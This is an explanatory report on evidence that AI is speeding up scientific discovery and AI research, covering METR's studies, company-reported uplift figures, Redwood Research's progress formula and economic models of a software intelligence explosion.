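The best-known systems in biology generate hypotheses and leave most of the experiments to people. Google's AI co-scientist, presented in February 2025, is a group of Gemini-based agents that propose explanations from the published literature, criticise them and rank them. It suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them inhibited leukaemia cells in laboratory tests. In another test, a group at Imperial College London asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its leading hypothesis matched what the group had already found in unpublished experiments. However, an earlier paper by the same group contained important clues, so the hypothesis was less original than it first appeared.

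Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse presented in May 2025, also interpreted results. It proposed a way to treat a common form of blindness, suggested experiments for people to carry out, analysed the data and used them to choose the next drugs to test. One of these, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, had the intended effect on retinal cells. Both projects are evidence that models can form hypotheses worth testing, but many drugs that work in cells later fail in patients.

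### Has the pace of discovery changed?

Announcements like these are hard to add up, so METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked at whether long-running counts of discoveries had started to rise faster, instead of at individual achievements. AI agents collected the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in the number of reported security flaws. Reports for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Firefox's rose from 210 to 342, and Microsoft's count was on track to reach about 2.5 times its 2025 level. More reports don't necessarily mean more dangerous flaws. In cURL, a common program for transferring data, reviewers rated 12 of the 15 flaws linked to AI as low severity. Across all software, the number of recorded flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with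 the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to be exploiting grew by only 10%.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but that the acceleration was hard to measure. AI models had solved many of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, but the dates of earlier solutions were too unreliable for a firm comparison. AI had also helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists.

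METR saw no clear acceleration in optimisation, where people try to make a known procedure faster or better. The series closest to AI research is the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time on fixed hardware. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but AI models had contributed only five of the improvements, and these made up a fairly small part of the total. Progress had been regular since September 2025 after several slow months, possibly because some contestants used AI without mentioning it. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual rate of around 50 rating points a year. In a similar contest with an image classifier, an AI system set the latest recognised record by cutting the time by about 23%, which wasn't unusual for that contest.

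Within three months, new results had made several of the mathematical series out of date. METR had counted six Millennium problems as open, but two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, have since been solved. Both are also on Stephen Smale's 1998 list, and the Riemann hypothesis is on David Hilbert's 1900 list, where METR had found no problems solved by AI.

The matrix multiplication exponent has changed the most. METR had classified it as optimisation and noted that humans had made every advance. Six improvements since 2010 had together lowered it by 0.0024, and OpenAI's model then lowered it by about 0.12, roughly fifty times as much. The new lower bound also ends the series. However, the exponent is an awkward example of optimisation, since each step is a theorem about enormous matrices and, as Maier says, the latest one won't change practical computing. The series that measure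 running programs, such as nanoGPT, remain METR's best public evidence against a general acceleration as of August.

Ordinary scientific papers had changed little before the summer. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers on a large preprint server in June and found no rise in the number of theorems per paper. He also had GPT-5.4 review 4,800 proofs. The share with errors seemed to rise in 2025, though it should have fallen if authors had been checking their work with AI. Many of the mistakes looked easy for a model to catch. Brand explains this by arguing that most researchers weren't yet using AI to check their work. However, his data mostly predate the models of autumn 2026, and METR found that monthly submissions in combinatorics nearly doubled between January and July.

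### Why checkable work advances faster

Automatic checking helps developers train a model by reinforcement learning, and it also helps when the model does research, because failures matter less. OpenAI's model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems in the October release. With an automatic check, failures on the other 91% waste only computing time. Without one, experts would have to read thousands of plausible papers to find the few hundred good ones, and a model with the same ability would be nearly useless to them. Biologists are in an even worse position, because each check may take weeks of lab work. Chan and colleagues expect progress in such fields to depend more on slow, noisy or costly feedback from the real world.

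But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. The nanoGPT contest times how long training takes to reach a target loss, so anyone can verify a new record, yet AI made little difference there. METR suggests that people may have spent far more money looking for security flaws, or that companies may keep improvements in training methods to themselves. Some developers also restrict their public models. Anthropic, for example, limited how much Fable 5 helps with developing frontier language models.

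How people count discoveries probably matters too. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, so a model can fail at most of them and still produce hundreds of results. Old software similarly has many undiscovered flaws. A speedrun has only one record, and each improvement leaves fewer easy gains. Claude Mythos Preview's 52-fold speed-up of deliberately unoptimised training code is therefore compatible with its successors' modest public record on nanoGPT. Frontier AI research includes both kinds of work, with many untried ideas as well as programs that good engineers have spent years improving.

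### Research taste

There is no automatic way to check the choice of a research question. Many discoveries now start from very general instructions. For example, Anthropic's staff found security flaws by giving Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find one in a given program. METR cautions that even when the prompt is simple, people may have used expertise to choose the target, train the model or verify the answer. METR also failed to get useful evaluation designs from models, which suggests that models are still weak at open-ended choices.

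Anthropic has tried to measure a smaller part of research taste, choosing the next step in the middle of an investigation. It used 129 real sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models were shown only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's. The proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

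Anthropic deliberately selected only moments when the person had made a poor choice, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Even a mediocre adviser could beat a known mistake about half the time. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices only as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The rise from 51% to 64% is more meaningful because every model faced the same moments, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred proposals that resembled its own.

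People at Anthropic disagree more about how much taste matters than about whether AI systems lack it. The company argues that big conceptual advances in AI arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that's right, a system could do most AI research with ordinary judgment. But somebody still has to notice which of many small-scale results will hold up in a large model, and the supervision project shows how easily even a near-perfect score can mislead on that.

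## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI that lacks research taste can still speed up research by programming and running experiments for people who have that taste. In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much AI helps them. Cited multipliers range from about 1.1 to more than 45, mostly because they measure different things.

### From lines of code to faster progress

People often confuse four quantities:

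- the share of code that AI writes
- output per person, such as the amount of code or the number of experiments
- *uplift* to the whole organisation, meaning how much faster it gets its work done with AI than without
- the pace of capability progress, meaning how quickly the company's models improve

AI can write nearly all the code without changing the pace of progress much. A researcher who works 40 hours a week might spend 16 of them writing code and the other 24 reading results, planning, talking to colleagues and waiting for experiments. If an agent starts writing 90% of her code, she might spend 1.6 hours writing the rest and 4.4 hours directing the agent and checking its work, so coding takes 6 hours instead of 16. She now finishes her old week's work in 30 hours, which makes her 1.33 times as productive. If she spends the ten spare hours directing the agent to write more code, she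 produces 2.7 times as much code as before, though the extra code may not be worth much.

If people like her do three quarters of the work at her company, and AI doesn't help with the rest, the company gets its work done 1.23 times as fast.

The last step, from uplift to progress, depends on how much research is limited by people's time. A rough formula comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from a group that works on AI safety. With computing power for experiments held fixed, it is

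progress = 2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

- L is the labour speed-up: how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it.
- The exponent of 0.55 is below 1 because people who work faster still have to share the same chips for their experiments.
- The fraction 2/3 is the share of AI progress that Redwood Research attributes to better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect.

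For L = 1.23, the formula gives 1.08, so this company's models improve 8% faster, even though AI writes 90% of its code and code per person has nearly tripled.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to AI. If agents also took over most of the analysis and planning, and everyone in the company worked four times as fast, progress would be 1.75 times as fast, but AI's share of the code would still be 90%. We therefore can't tell these cases apart from the code share alone. Redwood Research has guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of the code are less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

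### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures. Some come from its report on AI that builds itself, and the figure for AI-led research comes from its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Newer figures for code are in Anthropic's October securities filing, which Infobae reported.

| Source | Figure | Date | What it measures |
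|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026 | share of newly merged code that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic's filing | over 90% | September 2026 | share of code contributions that Claude wrote |
| Anthropic | 8× | second quarter of 2026 | code the typical engineer merged per day, compared with 2024 |
| Anthropic's filing | over 45× | third quarter of 2026 | daily code per engineer, compared with 2024 |
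| Anthropic | about 4× | March 2026 | median staff estimate of their own output with AI, compared with no AI |
| Anthropic | 26% | August 2026 | share of AI research and development that Claude led, under human supervision |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | mid-August 2026 | eight-hour days of agent running time per day of human work |

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, started to climb when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster once agents could work alone for longer. Anthropic warned that even the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The rise from 8× to 45× within a quarter supports that warning, because nothing else measured at Anthropic grew fivefold in those months, though the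 filing may count code somewhat differently.

Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company would never have assigned anyone to the job, so the estimate doesn't measure labour saved.

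The 26% is closer to a measure of research, because leading a piece of work involves more than typing it. It was under 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the number depends on the standard they used for leading. The rise over six months is more informative than the level, provided the raters applied the same standard throughout. Anthropic also tests how much Claude can speed up a small training program, and that gain rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold in a year. This test measures how good Claude is at one well-defined task, and a company could have a model that good at it without doing much of its research any faster.

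OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures how long its agents run, not how much they produce. Four agents that run for two hours make one agent-workday, whether they find a bug or make no progress. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, instead described the count as agents producing "more than three days of research output" for every day people work. The true output could be lower than that figure suggests, because agents often fail, or higher, because they work faster than people when they succeed.

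The rest of OpenAI's September account suggests that AI gives researchers real but incomplete help. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of agent computing a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users over $7,000. Each experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. But very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures of activity.

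By November, some OpenAI researchers were using up to $23,000 of computing a day, according to Udinmwen. Agents were succeeding at 79% of routine checks on training runs but doing far worse on complex inference software. How much agents speed up research depends on how much of researchers' work is of each kind.

Google has begun to publish similar data in the model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's comparison implies that Google's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks that take a person about nine minutes, compared with 12 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. These figures measure the length of tasks that agents can complete, not how much they speed up research. Such an agent could save hours for a researcher who has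 dozens of ten-minute tasks a day, but might save nothing for one who spends the day on a single hard problem.

### Self-reported uplift

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work, so asking them is an unreliable way to measure uplift. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR let developers use AI tools on some real software tasks but not on others. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* says that tasks took 19% longer with AI, even though the developers thought it was making them faster. METR also ran an agent on a few of the same tasks. Its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review, so a developer who relied on it would have had a lot to clean up.

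METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. It isn't evidence that the far stronger agents of late 2026 slow anyone down, but it shows that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong. That is a reason to distrust surveys about later models too.

Anthropic's fourfold estimate comes from such a survey. In March 2026, the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was 4×. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible. Answers also vary a lot between people. The forum post *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card (the safety document that comes with a model) in which power users reported a median uplift of 2× and a mean above 3×, so a few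 of them must have given very high numbers.

METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of such surveys in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because other evidence had appeared since the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

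### Does uplift exceed two?

Redwood Research guessed that the figure for Mythos Preview was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5× than 4×. In its formula, 1.55× speeds up progress by a factor of 1.18, and 4× speeds it up by a factor of 1.75. A credible figure of 4× would have shortened Redwood Research's median forecast for fully automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

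Much of the disagreement may be about what "4× more productive" means. Redwood Research separates several readings:

- Everyone at the company would have to work four times as fast, without AI, to match what they do with it. This is the labour speed-up L in the formula.
- The company would need four times as many people without AI. This is worth less, because extra people have to coordinate and can't shorten work that must happen in sequence.
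- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. This can be worth much less, because last week's work included tasks that people took on only because AI made them cheap.

Anthropic asked about projects people would have worked on regardless, which excludes some of the extra tasks they took on only because Claude made them easy. But a respondent thinking mainly about programming could still answer 4× and overlook the hours in which Claude didn't help. I. J. Good's argument depends on faster progress, and faster programming contributes to progress only in proportion to programming's share of the work.

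Anthropic and Redwood Research also disagreed about how much uplift would double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, or about 40× if the survey figure is taken at face value. Redwood Research's formula gives only 5.3×, and Redwood Research interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as requiring about 8×. The formula is uncertain, because Redwood Research considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for its exponent, and over that range a fourfold labour speed-up makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast.

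With this much uncertainty in each step from programming to progress, it would be better to measure progress directly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to do that. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

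The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the company made as much benchmark progress in the past year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

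The data included models that Anthropic hadn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out this reading. An earlier estimate, in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, was about 1.7.

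The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the first case, 1.4 is closer to the true figure. METR settled on a rate of around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

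All of this concerns well-specified tasks, which a program or language model can grade. METR acknowledges that progress on messier work may not have accelerated as much. Its staff also disagreed about parts of the assessment.

METR is less sure how much of the acceleration comes from AI. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a part in late 2025. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It also found that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon. So if METR is right, most of the speed-up comes from people working with AI.

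The public can't check the strongest evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which relied on redacted material, but much of that material had several plausible interpretations even to those who saw it. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, which is one reason to trust it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

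### A factor just below two

When Anthropic assesses the risks of automated research, it treats a doubling of the overall pace of progress as a threshold, which it calls "dramatic acceleration". In its public risk report of August 2026, the company placed itself below that threshold. Benzinga (2026) quoted Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the production code and that research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic also said it had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating.

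METR also read a private version. The central estimate in that version was a speed-up of just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

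METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, concluding from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's rules that the models had reached the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

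Anthropic's threshold compares the present pace with what it would be without AI, while the 1.9 figure compares it with the pace before October 2025. The speedup relative to no AI could be higher than 1.9, because staff already had coding agents for part of that earlier period, or lower, because the company changed in other ways during the year.

### Other explanations for the jump

Anthropic's trend roughly doubled in late 2025, and the forum writer nostalgebraist has an alternative explanation: Anthropic may have got the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The industry-wide index also sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts that acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 jump came from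 OpenAI's models and is absent from Anthropic's. Each company thus sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

This explanation fits the public data well. It would explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and why Epoch AI still saw a straight line for the industry in November. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute it, since a company can adopt a better training method without growing its total compute any faster. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on how Anthropic divided its compute, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. The redactions prevent outsiders from following its reasoning from that data to its conclusion.

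Model size could also have contributed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new class of models larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If so, part of its jump may have been a one-time gain. The analysis also shows that an earlier estimate of the change in Anthropic's slope moves from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the date chosen for the break. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's points and found that a one-time jump with Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits them quite well. A jump can therefore account for some of the 1.9, though dprkay thinks METR has good grounds for rejecting a jump with no change in slope.

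METR's estimate can also be converted back into uplift. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Under Redwood Research's formula, that requires a labour speed-up of about 3.8, close to what Anthropic's staff reported in March and far above 1.55. Using the all-developer pace of 1.4 instead gives a labour speed-up of about 2, and using METR's lowest figure of 1.1 gives about 1.2. These results assume that the chips available for experiments stayed fixed, and Redwood Research's range of exponents alone would put the 3.8 figure anywhere from 2.8 to more than 11. Whether uplift exceeds two therefore depends mainly on which slope is right.

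Redwood Research's guess was about a model from the spring, and uplift may have grown a lot by October. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. OpenAI's agents overtook its researchers in total working hours only after May, and the share of research led by Claude grew from almost nothing to 26% between February and August. But Anthropic's index has been rising faster since October 2025, when agents were doing much less. If AI is now the main cause, something else must have produced a similar speed-up in the first months and then faded as AI took over. METR's account allows for this, since it gives other factors a role in late 2025. nostalgebraist's explanation needs only one cause for the whole year, and it predicts that the index's slope won't change as the agents improve.

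## When AI-run AI research accelerates

In 2026 people still direct most AI research, and how much AI speeds them up is disputed. Economists have mostly modelled a later, simpler situation in which AI does all the research, and asked whether each improvement would make the next one come sooner.

### The standard model

Most of these models start from a formula that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in a whole economy. Applied to AI research, it is

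dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1–β)

- A is software efficiency. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- L is research labour, such as the number of researchers.
- δ is a constant that stands for the productivity of each researcher.
- λ sets the loss from working in parallel. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it only 1.52 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
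- β sets how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, then once A has doubled, the same researchers improve it each month by only 0.76 times the percentage they managed before.

Ideas normally get harder to find as research advances. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied fields from agriculture to computer chips and found that steady progress had required more and more research effort. In the formula, ideas get harder to find whenever β is above zero. A fixed number of researchers then improves A by a smaller percentage every year, and only a growing workforce can keep the growth rate steady.

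How fast the workforce has to grow depends on the *returns to research effort*, r = λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 0.8, research effort has to become 2.4 times as large every year for A to double every year.

No human workforce can grow like that for long, but a workforce of programs might. When software gets more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers. The usual assumption is that L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run them. Substituting this into the formula gives

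dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ–β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ–β). If C stays fixed, this rate rises with A when λ is larger than β, that is, when r is above 1. So progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the workforce grows fast enough to compensate. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls.

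If the acceleration goes far, people call it a *software intelligence explosion*, because it needs no extra chips. Making better chips, and more of them, could add further feedback. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat this separately in *Three types of intelligence explosion*.

The letter r can be confusing because it is used both for the returns to research effort, λ/β, and, in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for the whole exponent, 1+λ–β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ above or below it. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the returns to research effort are 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

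Ord also points out that the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, not increasingly intelligent ones. He calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

### A worked example

Suppose that AI has taken over all the research at a company, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4 months. The company can then run twice as many AI researchers, which makes progress 1.52 times as fast. The remaining ideas are harder, which multiplies the pace by 0.76. Together, these effects make progress 1.15 times as fast, so the second doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the first, or about 3.5 months. The third takes about 3 months, and so on.

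The pace is ten times the original once A has grown 100,000-fold, which takes between 16 and 17 doublings. Adding up the shrinking intervals gives

4 × (1 – 0.1) / (1 – 0.87) ≈ 28 months.

By then each doubling takes 12 days.

If β is 0.75 and everything else stays the same, doubling the workforce still multiplies the pace by 1.52, but the harder ideas multiply it by 0.59. Overall, the pace is multiplied by 0.90, so each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before.

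| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First ten doublings | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 23 months | 1 month |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 40 months | 4 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 67 months | 11 months |

The three cases end up very far apart but start out similar. The first three doublings take a total of 10.5 months in the first case, 12 in the second and 13.4 in the third. Estimates of software progress are so rough that an outside observer probably couldn't tell after a year which case was happening.

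### Estimating r from past progress

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r come from the period when people did the research. On a path of steady growth, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applied the Jones formula to software in this way. The most widely used numbers now come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

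They first measured effort by the number of research papers published each year in three fields. Combined with existing estimates of software progress, this gave central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use ideas from computer vision, such as the residual connections in Transformers, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed those ideas. Including all computer vision papers would overstate the effort, because most of them have nothing to do with language models.

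Ho and Whitfill also estimated research effort from the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, which gives 3.2-fold annual growth in total effort. Software efficiency tripled each year over the same period. Dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (1.1) by that of effort (1.15) gives an r of about 0.96.

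This measure leaves out the outside work OpenAI drew on, especially from universities. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

The second measure makes it easy to see how much depends on the rate of software progress, which is the uncertain factor in effective compute as well. With effort growing 3.2-fold a year, r is above 1 only if software efficiency grows faster than 3.2-fold. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect fall on both sides of that line:

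| Software progress per year | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | pre-training at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3× | pre-training | 0.95 |
| 3.5× | all of training | 1.1 |
| 10× | all of training | 2.0 |

All four estimates come from serious attempts to measure the same kind of progress, but they imply anything from a slowdown to a rapid acceleration. Until that range narrows, a claim that r is "probably above 1" mostly reflects which estimate of software progress the writer prefers.

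Chan and colleagues list several other reasons why the true value of r could differ. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, help mainly at large scale, so estimates from a period when computing power grew fast may be too high for a world where it stays fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, which makes them too low. The estimates also use A to measure how efficiently models train, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they run, and nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both.

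Ho and Whitfill discuss another possible correction, which accounts for experiments having to share a fixed stock of chips. A simple version divides all their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

### From r to a date

Even a perfect estimate of r, the ratio λ/β, wouldn't be enough to predict how soon an acceleration would come. The ratio determines whether research speeds up or slows down, but how fast that happens depends on the difference λ – β, and the data can't determine the two exponents separately.

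The best-known projection, by Chan and colleagues, averages Ho and Whitfill's results over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope the errors in λ and β cancel when one is divided by the other. The errors don't cancel when one is subtracted from the other. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.43, r is still 1.39, but progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 37 months instead of 17.

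Another problem is that economists have tested the Jones model on economies whose research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas in an intelligence explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model has no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. His version is more realistic but even harder to estimate.

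Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers can learn little more from statistics on past progress and that the field needs experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much they discover. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this would work and thought it would be more useful to study what stops AI from doing individual research tasks. Both kinds of evidence are missing. Studying those obstacles would provide evidence about when research becomes fully automated, while the experiments would provide evidence about what happens afterwards.

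### Simulating the first year

The case for expecting an explosion comes mainly from two papers by Tom Davidson and co-authors at the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that past returns to AI research are high enough for the feedback to overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the work. They also thought there were possible ways around two obstacles, the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power that experiments need.

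That paper left open how large the acceleration would be. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated it many times with values drawn from ranges for the uncertain inputs. Three inputs matter most:

- how much faster software progress becomes when the company first puts its automated researchers to work
- the returns to research effort, r
- how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits, with returns getting worse along the way

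In its summary, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one. "Years of progress" here means total progress at recent rates, from chips and software together, so better software also has to supply the progress that would normally come from better chips.

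The first input sets the starting point for everything else. Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on research tasks. That implies 20 million researcher-days of work per day, though they say the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. If the workforce grew 10,000-fold at once, a λ of 0.6 would make progress 250 times as fast. That isn't credible, since most of those researchers would be waiting for experiments to finish, but even a small part of such a jump would matter a great deal.

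In the worked example, software efficiency has been tripling every year, or doubling every 7.6 months, and effective compute as a whole has been growing about 16-fold a year. Three years of growth at that rate would be a 4,096-fold gain, or 12 doublings. With an r of 1.5, software alone could achieve this gain within a year if the automated researchers initially made progress four times as fast as today. With an r of 0.8, they would have to start at 14 times today's pace.

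So a large enough jump at the start can produce a year of dramatic progress even if r is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. The value of r matters more for what happens afterward, because progress slows again if returns are low.

Davidson has called the third input especially speculative. He estimated it by asking various people how far AI software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, he agreed that the range should have been much wider, which would put more probability on the most extreme outcomes. Both percentages also depend on estimates of r that draw heavily on the same few datasets. The percentages are better read as the beliefs of two well-informed people than as measurements.

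### Acceleration without an asymptote

When r is above 1, progress in the standard model accelerates to infinity by a particular date. In the worked example, progress is ten times as fast after 28 months, and infinitely many more doublings occur in the following three months. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, or *asymptote*, at about month 31.

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers generally expect the model to stop being accurate before the asymptote. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that the asymptote is partly a product of the chosen formula, and that acceleration is possible without an asymptote.

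His first argument keeps the continuous mathematics but changes the formula. It assumes that AI researchers learn from each other, so each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, with a bonus proportional to the logarithm of that number. The growth of A is then proportional to A × log(A), which is faster than exponential growth. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A soon becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

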